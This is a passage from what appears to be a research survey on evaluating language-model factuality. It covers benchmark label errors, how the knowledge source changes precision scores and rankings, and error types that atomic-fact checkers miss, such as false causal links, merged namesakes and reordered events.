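The agent alone was right on 104 claims, or 72.7%. Replacing the experts' labels with the agent's would have raised accuracy by 12 points, and the experts' judgment added almost 8 more. When only one side was right, the experts ended up with the correct verdict on 51 of 63 claims, which is good evidence that they could weigh the agent's arguments and did not simply defer to it. But they abandoned a correct verdict on 4 of the 23 claims where only they had been right. The loop also couldn't correct the 16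 claims that both had got wrong, because it sends only disagreements to the auditor.

The cause of the later gains is less clear, because each round brought a stronger agent and also gave the experts another look at the same claims. The experiment had no group that reviewed its labels again without an agent, so its results don't show how much the extra look alone helped.

A test without people suggests that the agents mattered more. When one agent audited another, the result was more accurate than either agent alone, and it made little difference whether the weaker or the stronger agent was the auditor. Huang and colleagues conclude that the available evidence limits an audit more than the auditor's skill does. If so, the specialists had better evidence to consider in round 3 than in round 1, but hadn't become much better at checking claims.

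The method may also bias comparisons of verifiers on the finished benchmark. DeepFact-Eval, Huang and colleagues' own verifier, was the challenger in two of the three audits, and its successful objections are now part of the answer key. With GPT-4.1, it scored 83.4% on the benchmark, while the best other verifier scored 69.1%. Experts approved the changes, and most of the gap may be real, but most of the other verifiers had no chance to contest the labels. Huang and colleagues plan to publish each version with a record of its changes and to have experts review the benchmark again once updates exceed 5% of its verdicts.

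### Labels for whole summaries

A label can also be wrong because annotators apply a more lenient rule than researchers assume. Most summarization benchmarks treat a summary as faithful only if every sentence in it is faithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) argue in *Averaging Bias* that annotators often accept a summary when most of its sentences are faithful.

Five open-weight language models judged each sentence in four collections of summaries that had one label per summary. Each summary then received two scores, one from applying the strict rule to its sentence verdicts and one from averaging them. On two of the collections, the average correlated better with the human labels for all five judges. On the other two, it did so for three of the five. The correlations were modest. For Qwen3-32B on the summaries from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, they were 0.47 for the average and 0.39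 for the strict rule.

False alarms by the judges could produce the same pattern, because they distort the strict result more than they distort the average. To test this, Zhang and colleagues calculated how accurate the judges had to be for the comparison to remain valid. They compared the five judges' verdicts with a person's on 492 sentences and found that all five were accurate enough.

They also looked for errors directly by selecting summaries labeled "faithful" that contained at least one sentence all five judges had flagged. These made up between 2% and 40% of the "faithful" summaries, depending on the collection. An annotator reviewed 78 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. Not all of these errors are evidence of averaging. In HaluEval, many were menu text and other website leftovers in the reference summaries, which suggests poor source data.

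These findings suggest another reason why, in SummaC, the average of the sentence scores matched human labels better than the lowest score did. False alarms probably played a part, but errors in the labels may also have favored averaging, because a verifier that correctly rejects a summary for one bad sentence is marked wrong if the annotator overlooked that sentence. Copying a whole summary's label to each of its sentences is also unsafe.

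### Using models to find wrong labels

Models can help people find these mistakes. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had four language models relabel 640 examples from four factual consistency datasets. Two of the researchers then reviewed every example where the models' combined verdict differed from the original label, without seeing either the verdict or the label. They found that 6.2% to 21.2% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. When the models were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, the reviewers agreed over two thirds of the time.

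If reviewers examine only the cases where a model and a label disagree, each correction raises the model's score. They miss the cases where the model agrees with a wrong label, and correcting those would lower its score. Nahum and colleagues' label error rates may therefore be too low, and the models' accuracy after correction too high.

Huang and colleagues' results on older benchmarks have the same limitation. DeepFact-Eval's verdicts differed from 29 of 188 labels in SciFact, a collection of scientific claims. In 12 of these cases, the supplied evidence did not justify the label. Experts could settle only 10 of the other 17, and they agreed with DeepFact-Eval's verdict in 4 of those 10. Huang and colleagues extrapolated from these cases to raise DeepFact-Eval's estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%, but they did not review the labels that matched its verdicts.

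### Why agreement does not establish correctness

Researchers usually defend their labels by reporting how often annotators agreed. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) notes that agreement is easy to calculate because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and that annotation teams often treat it as a substitute for the truth.

Annotators can agree because they make the same mistakes, so high agreement doesn't show that their labels are correct. If two annotators are each right on 90% of yes-or-no verdicts and make their mistakes independently, they will agree 82% of the time. If two others are each right on only 80% but make the same mistakes because both trust the first search result, they will always agree. The less accurate pair looks more reliable, and Cohen's kappa doesn't fix this, because it corrects for chance agreement and not for shared mistakes. The annotators who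 checked biographies for FActScore all consulted Wikipedia, so their high agreement can't reveal errors in Wikipedia.

Annotators may also agree because one defers to another. In a pilot for *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues found that a second annotator from a slightly different specialty often adopted the first one's verdict. Outside influence may also affect repeat verdicts from the same person. When the specialists rechecked ordinary claims about a month after the main study, they gave the same verdict as before on 92.7% of them, but they could see all the agents' verdicts and reasons.

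Labels can be wrong even when they rest on agreement between people with different views. *COMMUNITYFACT* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers add to posts on X. A note becomes public only after contributors with diverse viewpoints rate it helpful. The researchers independently judged a sample of the resulting claims and agreed with 90.3% of the labels. Some mismatches arose because the language model that extracted the claims had made them more specific than the notes. Others concerned contested matters, such as the status of Kashmir, where both verdicts could be reasonable.

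## How much does the choice of knowledge source change the conclusion?

Annotators who make no mistakes can still reach different verdicts on the same claim if one consults Wikipedia and the other searches the web, and so can automatic checkers. Changing the knowledge source can move a model's factual precision by 20 points or more and sometimes changes which of two models looks more accurate.

### Five training methods on one benchmark

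The clearest example is *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, which checks the same responses against two sources. It compares five published methods of training a model to be more factual, whose inventors had tested them with different models, questions and scores. One of the five comes from *FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024). Another, called FactGRPO here, is the method that Chen and colleagues trained with VeriScore.

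The researchers applied all five methods to one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and scored the results the same way. Each resulting model wrote biographies and answered 253 fact-seeking instructions from Alpaca-Fact, and VeriScore checked every claim against ten web search results. GPT-4o graded the models' answers to 1,000 short questions from SimpleQA and 817 from TruthfulQA. The table gives the results for biographies.

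| Method | What the training rewards | Claims per biography | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 27.6 | 0.351 |
| FLAME | A high share of supported facts | 23.5 | 0.338 |
| FactAlign | A high F1@K, and sentences whose facts are all supported | 27.1 | 0.343 |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, and declining over answering wrongly | 29.8 | 0.281 |
| FactGRPO | Supported claims, with a small bonus for relevance | 25.4 | 0.342 |
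| FAITH | Short answers that fit what the model is estimated to know | 0.6 | 0.374 |

KnowRL's precision was significantly lower than the original model's, and no other method's precision differed significantly from the original's. FAITH seems to lead only because its biographies averaged three words. On the short questions, no method was significantly more accurate than the original model, and on TruthfulQA FAITH lost 25 points and FactGRPO lost 18.

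These results don't refute the published gains, because the researchers trained each method only once, on a small model and with less compute than the original studies used. FactGRPO, for example, ran for about a tenth of its original training steps. But the responses are still useful for testing the evaluation, since the researchers could score the same text in different ways.

### The same biographies checked against Wikipedia

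The researchers then checked the biographies' claims against a 2023 copy of each person's Wikipedia article. The original model's precision fell from 0.351 to 0.140, and the other models that wrote full biographies also lost about 20 points. The article passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results had supported.

The published averages show how many verdicts depended on the source. For the original model's 27.6 claims per biography, they imply roughly this split:

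| | Supported by the article | Not supported by the article |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by web results | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Not supported by web results | 0.5 | 15.1 |

About seven claims in each biography therefore passed with the web and failed with Wikipedia, while very few did the reverse.

The ranking also depended on the source. FLAME and FactGRPO scored slightly below the original model with web results but above it with Wikipedia, where FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. A researcher who used only Wikipedia would have reported that FactGRPO made the biographies more precise, while one who used only web results would have reported no improvement. KnowRL, which had the largest drop with web results, was significantly worse than the original model with both sources.

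The method of finding evidence changed along with the source. For the Wikipedia check, the researchers cut each article into 25-word windows and selected those that shared the most important words with the claim. Some of the 20-point drop may therefore come from evidence in the article that the program missed or cut in half.

### Other choices that change the score

The researchers also varied several other parts of the evaluation while keeping the responses the same.

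| Choice | Change in the score | Change in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Web results or the person's Wikipedia article | About 20 points of precision on biographies | FLAME and FactGRPO move above the original model |
| Whether irrelevant claims count | 4 to 7 points of precision on biographies, 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact | On biographies, FLAME, FactAlign and FactGRPO move above the original model, though not significantly |
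| *K* = 5 or *K* = 29 in F1@K | About 11 points on full-length biographies | None |
| GPT-4o or gpt-oss-120b as the judge | 2 to 6 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA | FLAME overtakes FactAlign for first place |

The relevance filter removes claims that are true but don't answer the question. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a FactGRPO model replied that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. VeriScore counted claims such as "Garden designers design and plan gardens" as supported, and the response scored 0.93 out of 1 on the main part of the training reward.

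A change in *K* can alter a conclusion even when the ranking stays the same. With *K* set to 20, FactGRPO's F1@K on biographies after the relevance filter was 1.7 points above the original model's, a statistically significant gain. Adding one more version of FactGRPO to the pool of models raised the median number of claims to 23, and with *K* set to 23 the gain was no longer significant.

Repeating the same evaluation also gives different results. When VeriScore processed the same responses twice, it extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of them. In another test, on 64 prompts, two evaluations of the same model differed by 1.5 points. The researchers had initially measured a 2.7-point gain for FactAlign's released model, so they repeated that comparison, scoring both models in the same session.

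The rule for scoring abstentions can matter even more. KnowRL's released model seemed to improve on SimpleQA, from 2.0% to 5.7%, but that score excludes questions the model declines to answer. The model attempted 449 of 500 questions before training and got nine right, compared with 35 attempted and two right afterwards.

The researchers conclude that their evaluation choices affected the scores more than the training methods did. This holds for the choice of knowledge source on biographies, since the largest effect of any method on full-length biographies was KnowRL's loss of 7 points. On TruthfulQA, however, FAITH and FactGRPO lost far more points than any score gained or lost from changing the judge. The new judge changed up to a third of the individual labels, but many of those changes must have canceled out or moved answers between "incorrect" and "not attempted".

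### What the human audit found

To check VeriScore's verdicts, two of the researchers independently labeled 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models, without seeing the automatic verdicts. They judged only whether the retrieved evidence supported each claim. They agreed with each other on 78% of the verdicts about web evidence, with a kappa of 0.50.

Where the two annotators gave the same answer, they agreed with 97% of VeriScore's decisions to accept a claim but only 65% of its decisions to reject one. The web results therefore supported about a third of the rejected claims, and the precision VeriScore reports is probably too low. The relevance filter also removed too many claims. The annotators agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one, so the drops of 4 to 15 points are probably too large.

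The audit also helps show whether the verifier's mistakes explain the gap between the two sources. Using web results, VeriScore accepted 12.0 of the original model's 27.6 claims per biography, or 43%. If the audit's rates held for these claims, web results would support about 62%. Against Wikipedia, the annotators confirmed 76% of the verifier's acceptances and 78% of its rejections, which would raise the supported share from 20% to about 33%. These estimates are rough because the rates come from a small sample balanced across verdicts and only from claims on which the annotators agreed. Still, correcting the verdicts doesn't close the gap, which probably comes from what the sources contain and what the search finds in them.

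### Evidence that the source matters less

Huang and Chen, by contrast, concluded that changing the knowledge source had very little effect on the results. To save money, they replaced Google with Wikipedia in SAFE, the search-based method that VeriScore later built on. In preliminary experiments, their version's counts of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, and its counts of unsupported claims at 0.82.

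But two sets of scores can correlate closely and still differ in level, as they did in OpenFActScore. Longer responses usually contain more supported claims whichever source the checker uses, and this alone can produce a high correlation. In the invented example below, two models each write three responses.

| | Supported claims, Google | Average | Supported claims, Wikipedia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
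| Model A | 20, 30, 40 | 30 | 10, 15, 20 | 15 |
| Model B | 22, 32, 42 | 32 | 9, 14, 19 | 14 |

Across the six responses, the number of claims supported by Wikipedia correlates at 0.97 with the number supported by Google. But Wikipedia supports only about half as many claims, and which model has more supported claims depends on the source.

A test in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* gives Huang and Chen stronger support. The researchers compared FactAlign's released model with the model it was trained from, on 190 prompts that ask for long answers about specific subjects. F1@K, with *K* set to 100, rose by 2.7 points when the checker searched the web and by 3.1 points when it searched Wikipedia, so both sources led to the same conclusion about the training.

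The source may have mattered less here because the checker searched all of Wikipedia, while for the biographies it searched only the article about the person. Wikipedia may also cover the subjects of these prompts better than it covers the details of obscure people's lives.

### The same checkers with Wikipedia and Google

*FactReasoner* compared several checkers on 157 of the original ChatGPT biographies, whose facts people had already labeled using Wikipedia. Each checker judged the same facts twice, once with up to three Wikipedia results per fact and once with up to five Google results. All the checkers used Llama 3.1 70B. The biographies' precision was 0.62 according to the human labels.

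| Checker | Precision, Wikipedia | Precision, Google | F1, Wikipedia | F1, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore-style | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| VeriScore-style | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| FactReasoner, using each fact's own results | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| FactReasoner, using the results for all facts | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Every checker found more support with Google. The VeriScore-style checker went from 24 points below the human figure to 10 points above it.

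The last row shows that a checker can identify supported facts equally well with two sources, as measured by F1, and still give very different scores. The averages imply that, with Wikipedia, FactReasoner wrongly accepted about three of a biography's 31 facts and wrongly rejected about four, so the mistakes nearly canceled out. With Google, it wrongly accepted about six and wrongly rejected about two, so most of the wrong acceptances were not offset.

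The researchers suggest that Google's noisier results led the checkers to mark unsupported claims as supported. The human labels may also be part of the reason, because they are based only on Wikipedia and so penalize a checker that finds good evidence elsewhere on the web.

The amount of text a checker uses from a source can matter as much as the choice of source. FactReasoner's precision rose by 18 points when it compared each fact with the Wikipedia results for all the facts, instead of only that fact's own results. Switching from Wikipedia to Google then raised precision by another 17 points.

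The gap was wider on 200 questions from AskHistorians, a history forum on Reddit. FactReasoner's precision was 0.45 with Wikipedia and 0.76 with Google. With Google, the average answer had 17 supported facts instead of 10, and 3 undecided facts instead of 10. It had about one contradicted fact with either source, so the two sources rarely disagreed. The Wikipedia results didn't contain many of the facts, which the researchers attribute to Wikipedia's narrower coverage of these topics.

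### How FactReasoner weighs conflicting evidence

Most checkers give a language model the evidence and use its verdict. FactReasoner instead calculates the probability that each fact is true. Each fact starts at 0.5, a neutral value, and each retrieved passage starts at 0.99, on the assumption that the source is reliable. A language model then judges whether each passage entails the fact, contradicts it or does neither, and the program uses the model's probability for that judgment as the strength of the evidence.

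Suppose one passage entails a fact with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. If both passages are reliable, the weight in favor of the fact is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08, and the weight against it is 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. The probability that the fact is true is then

$$\frac{0.08}{0.08+0.18}\approx 0.31$$

Allowing for a 1% chance that each passage is wrong raises the probability to 0.32. This is below 0.5, so the fact counts as unsupported. In the paper's version of this example, a third passage contradicts the second, which weakens the evidence against the fact. Its probability rises to 0.59, and it counts as supported.

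Comparing the passages with one another made almost no difference in the experiments, because most of the related passages agreed. The method might help more on disputed subjects. It also lets researchers give a less reliable source a lower starting probability, but they would have to decide how reliable each source is.

### When the model itself can use different sources

A model's results also depend on which sources it can use when it writes its answer, and these differ across the four parts of the FACTS suite. The table gives the accuracy of five of the 15 models that Cheng and colleagues tested, with each model's rank in brackets.

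| Model | Memory only | Web search | Supplied document | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% (1) | 83.8% (1) | 69.0% (4) | 46.1% (2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% (2) | 63.9% (13) | 74.2% (1) | 46.9% (1) |
| o3 | 57.1% (4) | 74.8% (4) | 36.2% (14) | 39.9% (8) |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% (10) | 73.2% (6) | 62.1% (5) | 39.2% (9) |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% (14) | 67.9% (7) | 58.3% (7) | 41.5% (5) |

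Gemini 2.5 Pro scored twice as high as Claude 4.5 Opus when the models answered from memory, but 9 points lower when they used search. These results show how much rankings can change with the knowledge source. They date from December 2025, so they don't show which model is best now.

The 43-point gap between Claude's scores from memory and with search does not measure how much search helped, because the two tests used different questions. The memory questions ask for a single fact that appears on Wikipedia. Many of the search questions need several steps, such as finding who had the most-followed Instagram account in 2017 and then counting that person's earlier solo albums. All the models used the same search engine. On an early version of the largest group of search questions, the Gemini models of the time scored 30% without search and 38% with it.

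Cheng and colleagues' choice of questions may also have affected the ranking. They removed search questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, so that model could gain little from its memory, and it came last with search. Scores also depend on how often a model declines to answer. GPT-5 mini declined 68% of the memory questions and was right on half of those it attempted. Claude 4.5 Opus declined only 14%, so refusals explain little of its low score.

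Search may make little difference on everyday questions. In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected questions from real chatbot conversations and gave the factual ones to three models, with and without search. Loki, a fact-checking program, split the answers into claims and checked them with Google.

| Model | Factuality without search | Factuality with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.890 | 0.896 |
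| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.878 | 0.852 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.867 | 0.916 |

Only Gemini improved significantly, moving from last place to first. The models already did well without search, so they had less room to improve than on questions chosen to require search.

### Coverage, excerpts and dates

A claim can fail because the source doesn't cover the subject, because the checker reads the wrong excerpt or because the source is out of date. "Checked against Wikipedia" can therefore describe quite different tests:

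| Work | What the checker searched | What it read |
|---|---|---|
| *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (biographies) | The person's article, in a copy from 2023 | Windows of 25 words |
| Huang and Chen | All of Wikipedia, in a copy from December 2021 | The three best passages per search, from up to two searches |
| *FactReasoner* | Wikipedia's website | Up to three results per fact, with at most 4,000 characters each |
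| Bang and colleagues | The page behind the question, and pages whose titles contain names from it | The five best passages of 256 tokens |

A short excerpt can contain a fact without the context needed to confirm it. If an article says "She moved to Vienna in 1920" and later "She won the prize the following year", a 25-word window may include only the second sentence. A checker that requires support for every part of a claim would then reject the true claim that she won in 1921. A longer passage would probably include both sentences, but it would also give the checker more irrelevant text to process.

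A source can cover one kind of question well and another poorly. *UFO* (Huang, Dou and colleagues, 2024) describes a checker that looks for an answer in one source and moves to the next if it finds none. On questions about common misconceptions, starting with evidence written by people improved the results. When models wrote about news events, search results and a language model's own knowledge worked better than the supplied articles and summaries, which left out many of the details the models mentioned. However, the study measured how consistently the scores separated six models from one another, and scores can do that well even if many of the verdicts are wrong.

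The date of the knowledge source can reverse the verdict on an answer. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data ended in September 2023. When asked about the latest Summer Olympics, it names the Tokyo Games of 2021. A checker that searches the web after the Paris Games of 2024 should reject this answer, but one that uses a copy of Wikipedia from December 2021 should accept it. The second checker would also find no support for a newer model's correct answer, so older copies can make newer models look worse on recent events.

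### Source credibility and circular checking

Web search covers more subjects than Wikipedia, but the quality of the pages varies. Ceron and colleagues looked up the credibility ratings of the websites the three models retrieved. For factual questions, 77% of GPT-5.4's informational sources had a high rating, compared with 67% of Claude's and 63% of Gemini's. Gemini nevertheless had the highest factuality score with search, though three models are too few to show that credibility is unimportant. The ratings also cover only Western sources, and they apply to the pages the models used, not the pages Loki used to check the models' answers.

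Checking becomes circular when the model and the checker rely on the same pages. If a model copies a wrong date from a website and the checker finds the same website, the checker will mark the date as supported. Any evaluation that uses web search to check a model that also searches the web has this problem to some degree. In one experiment, *UFO* added the pages that Bing Chat had retrieved to the checker's evidence. This helped the scores separate the models on three sets of questions, but a page that had misled Bing Chat could also confirm its mistake.

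Errors in a knowledge source do more harm when several pages repeat them. FactReasoner's formula treats pages as independent evidence, even though one may have copied another. If two pages each entail a false claim with probability 0.8, the formula gives the claim a probability of about 0.94.

Training can introduce circularity too. FactAlign rewards a model for claims that Wikipedia supports, so a higher score against Wikipedia might show only that the model has learned to write what Wikipedia contains. The gain of 2.7 points when claims were checked by web search is evidence against this, because training did not use web results. A check by people would be stronger evidence, since much of the web repeats Wikipedia.

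### The case for a fixed source

Bang and colleagues check long answers against a fixed set of Wikipedia pages, partly because they want to measure hallucination rather than factual accuracy in general. They define a hallucination as text that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. The answer about Tokyo is factually wrong, but it isn't a hallucination under this definition because it matches the training data.

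As with the FACTS memory questions, an answer that contradicts Wikipedia suggests that the model failed to recall something from its training. Web results include facts published after training ended, so checking answers against them can't distinguish an outdated model from one that invents things. Bang and colleagues accept that web search is better for measuring whether answers are true today. They also write their questions from Wikipedia pages and leave out the more obscure half, which makes gaps in coverage less likely.

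A fixed copy also lets researchers repeat the test later with the same evidence. But it covers only part of a model's training data. A model may repeat a statement that appears in a news article or a book but not in Wikipedia. This would not be a hallucination under Bang and colleagues' definition, because the training data supports the statement, but their checker would still mark it as unsupported.

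Researchers comparing models can check the same claims against both a fixed source and the web. KnowRL's loss of precision on biographies appeared with both sources, so the choice of source probably doesn't explain it. FactGRPO's gain in precision appeared only with Wikipedia, so people would need to check it before anyone could conclude that the training had made the model more accurate.

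## Which errors does each method find, and which does it miss?

Two checkers can give a text the same score while rejecting different parts of it. Suppose a model receives a document about an invented botanist and writes this biography:

> The botanist Marta Velden was born in Utrecht in 1902. She studied in Leiden, worked in Java and played the cello. She gave up teaching because a fire destroyed her plant collection.

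Velden was born in 1912, but the document gives the wrong year. She did play the cello, which the document doesn't mention. The document records the fire and the end of her teaching without connecting them. She actually stopped teaching to look after her mother.

An atomic-fact method would split the biography into eight claims. The table shows the verdicts of a verifier that makes no mistakes.

| Claim | Against the document | Against accurate web evidence |
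|---|---|---|
| Velden was a botanist | Supported | Supported |
| She was born in Utrecht | Supported | Supported |
| She was born in 1902 | Supported | **Contradicted** |
| She studied in Leiden | Supported | Supported |
| She worked in Java | Supported | Supported |
| She played the cello | **Absent** | Supported |
| She gave up teaching | Supported | Supported |
| A fire destroyed her plant collection | Supported | Supported |

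Factual precision is 7/8 with either source, but checking against the document rejects the claim about the cello, while checking against the web rejects the birth year. Neither check finds the false "because", since splitting the last sentence into two claims drops that word, and both claims are true.

A strict check of whole sentences against the document rejects the sentence that mentions the cello and the one that blames the fire. An expert who judges whether each sentence is true rejects the one with the birth year and the one that blames the fire. Each method accepts one of the three sentences, but they agree only on rejecting the one that blames the fire.

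SummaC-ZS would probably also give the sentence about the fire a low score. This would be weak evidence that it had detected the false link, because it can score a true sentence just as low when the support is spread over two document sentences.

Suppose Velden is known mainly for breeding a disease-resistant wheat, which the document describes but the biography leaves out. The next table shows what happens to four measures if the model adds either the wheat or the name of Velden's cat, which is also in the document. The reference list contains ten important facts, six of which are in the original biography.

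| Measure | Original | Wheat added | Cat added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision against the document | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| F1@K, with *K* = 8 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Recall against the reference list | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Rubric criterion that requires the wheat | Not met | Met | Not met |

F1@K gives a supported fact about the cat as much credit as one about the wheat. Only the reference list and the rubric detect that the wheat is missing, because someone decided in advance that the answer should include it.

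### False links between true claims

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) has a category for statements that a summary puts in the wrong order or joins with the wrong connecting word, such as a false "because". *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (2022) found that SummaC did well on wrong names and on material from outside the source, while two other measures were better at identifying wrongly linked sentences.

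Liu, Zhang and colleagues (*VeriFact*, 2025) studied how often splitting a text loses such links. They used SAFE's extraction step to extract 451 facts from answers to 14 real user prompts. Four annotators then compared the facts with the answers.

The annotators judged 12.7% of the extracted facts incomplete, and about half of these had lost a condition. One answer said that the price of gold could fall by 20% to 50% if people stopped wanting it for jewelry, but SAFE extracted the fall in price without the condition. On average, SAFE extracted 24.5 facts from each answer and missed 1.24 links of time, cause or condition. A verifier can't reject a false link that is missing from its list of facts, so a score can miss the error. The study doesn't show how often this happens, because the annotators counted lost links whether or not they were true.

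Some methods are designed to keep the links between facts. VeriFact uses three language models to look for missing links and adds those they find as extra facts, which reduced the number of missing links by 37%. *Face4RAG* (2024) adds a second stage after the usual check, where GPT-4 compares the logical connections in an answer with those in the source. TriQua, the method from Liu and colleagues that attaches qualifiers to facts, can record a cause as a qualifier. In Velden's biography, the cause would become a ninth unit, and precision would fall from 7/8 to 7/9 with either source. TriQua's published experiments don't test false links separately, so it is unclear how often it would detect one.

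Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking and found no criterion under which splitting a claim preserves its truth. They also discuss how a logically sound text can mislead because readers infer more than it states. This can happen even when a checker keeps every stated link. If the biography said, "A fire destroyed her plant collection. She gave up teaching," both sentences would pass a strict check, but many readers would assume she gave up teaching because of the fire.

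### Facts about different people with the same name

A text can also be false as a whole when each of its facts is true but they belong to different people. Llama-13b-chat, a model from 2023, wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. A swimmer called Dick Hanley was born in 1936, and an American football figure of the same name died in 1970. Wikipedia supports each fact, so the biography's FActScore is 100%. Decontextualisation that only adds the full name wouldn't help, because both men share it.

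Chiang and Lee (2024) tested for this problem in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*. They collected 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, with an average of 4.6 entries per name. For each name, they gave a model five retrieved passages, which could come from several people's pages, and asked it for a biography with citations.

Their measure, D-FActScore, changes what each fact is checked against:

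1. It extracts atomic facts in the same way as FActScore.
2. It groups the facts that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same person.
3. It finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group.
4. It checks every fact in the group against that page alone.

A biography that keeps people with the same name apart scores no lower on D-FActScore than on FActScore. One passage described two men called Joseph F. Smith, a church leader and a Pennsylvania politician, and scored 87% on both. Another merged three men called John Hemming into one explorer with a degree in physics, and scored 100% on FActScore but 71% on D-FActScore.

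Three annotators labeled 300 biographies, 100 from each of three models. The last two columns show, on average, how many people a reader would think each biography described and how many people it actually contained facts about.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People described | People whose facts appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2023) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
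| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama scored 2.9 points higher than Tulu on FActScore but 4.8 points lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which raises FActScore, while Tulu copied less but was better at keeping facts about different people separate.

An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators did, but it underestimated the problem. Llama's FActScore and D-FActScore differed by 16.4 points when annotators did the scoring and by only 8.9 when the program did. The annotators put Llama ahead of Tulu on FActScore and behind it on D-FActScore. The program put Tulu slightly ahead on FActScore too, so on these 300 biographies the reversal appears only in the human labels.

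The names were chosen to be confusing and the models are old, so the results don't show how often current models merge different people in ordinary use. They do show that a biography can have a FActScore close to 100% and still be seriously misleading. D-FActScore would still miss the false "because" about Velden, since every fact concerns the same woman. Chiang and Lee acknowledge this limit, giving the example of a sentence that presents Mount Fuji's height as the reason for Tokyo's large population.

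### True events in a misleading order

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested whether checkers can detect stories that rearrange true events. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. If a text puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

The MontageLie benchmark starts from 1,303 television transcripts and literary texts, each with a correct summary. GPT-4o mini split each summary into a chronological list of events. A program then shuffled the list, and GPT-4o mini wrote a new text one event at a time, presenting each event as the next thing to happen.

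Each summary has four false versions, which differ in how many pairs of events are in the wrong order. The easiest version reverses 80% to 90% of the pairs and the hardest reverses 5% to 15%. A summary with ten events has 45 pairs, so its hardest version reverses three to six of them. Two people reviewed 200 false versions and found that nearly all changed the story's meaning while keeping the individual events intact.

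The table gives each method's AUC for telling correct summaries from false ones (0.5 is guessing).

| Method | Easiest | Hardest | Average of all four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o mini | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o mini, judging the whole text | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| DoveScore with GPT-4o mini | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

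FActScore was no better than guessing and gave high scores to correct and false summaries alike. A stronger verifier wouldn't help it much, because the source does support the individual facts. GPT-4o mini did better when it judged the whole text, where it could compare the order of events. It was the best existing checker that Zheng and colleagues tested, but it dates from 2024, so newer models may do considerably better at judging whole texts.

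DoveScore, their own method, adds a check on order. It separates events from descriptions, such as a character's job, and verifies both against the source. It then sorts the supported events twice, once as they happen in the source and once as they happen in the text. The score is

$$\alpha\,S_E\,S_{EO}+(1-\alpha)\,S_D$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of facts that are events, $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the shares of events and descriptions that the source supports, and $S_{EO}$ is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Suppose a text has six events and two descriptions, all supported. FActScore gives it 100% in any order. If 3 of the 15 event pairs are reversed, $S_{EO}$ is 0.8 and DoveScore gives 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25, or 0.85. If the whole sequence is reversed, it gives 0.25.

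DoveScore was about 15 points better than FActScore with the same language model, so checking the order helped. But it was only one point better than asking that model to judge the whole text, and it was slightly worse on the hardest versions. Zheng and colleagues say the sorting step most needs work.

DoveScore can also miss a false causal claim, because it checks the order of events but not whether one caused the other. Velden's fire did happen before she gave up teaching, so DoveScore would give the sentence full marks.

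### Omissions and refusals

In VeriFact, Liu and colleagues built FactRBench, a benchmark of 1,096 prompts that measures recall against reference facts. For some prompts, the reference facts come from popular answers that people wrote on Reddit's specialist forums. For the rest, the researchers had four language models answer the prompt and kept the claims that a web search supported. They found that the models with the highest precision didn't always have the highest recall.

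Such lists can be long, averaging about 71 facts per response for the prompts that language models answered. If every fact counted equally, leaving out the one fact the reader needed would barely lower recall. *Beyond Precision* (2026) therefore weights reference facts by their relevance and importance. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) describes another kind of omission, in which an answer presents one side of a dispute without mentioning that the sources conflict.

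Some faithfulness scores reward refusals, even though a refusal omits all the requested information. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted invented facts into long texts based on Balzac's novels and gave four models 30-question quizzes. Some questions required recalling an inserted fact, and others required an inference from several facts. The rest tested whether the model would respond that the answer wasn't in the text. The study's faithfulness score covers only this last group.

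Each model took the quizzes with a standard prompt and with a stricter one that told it not to make anything up and to reply "Not mentioned" if the text gave no answer. These are the results for ChatGPT-5-mini with texts of the maximum length it accepts:

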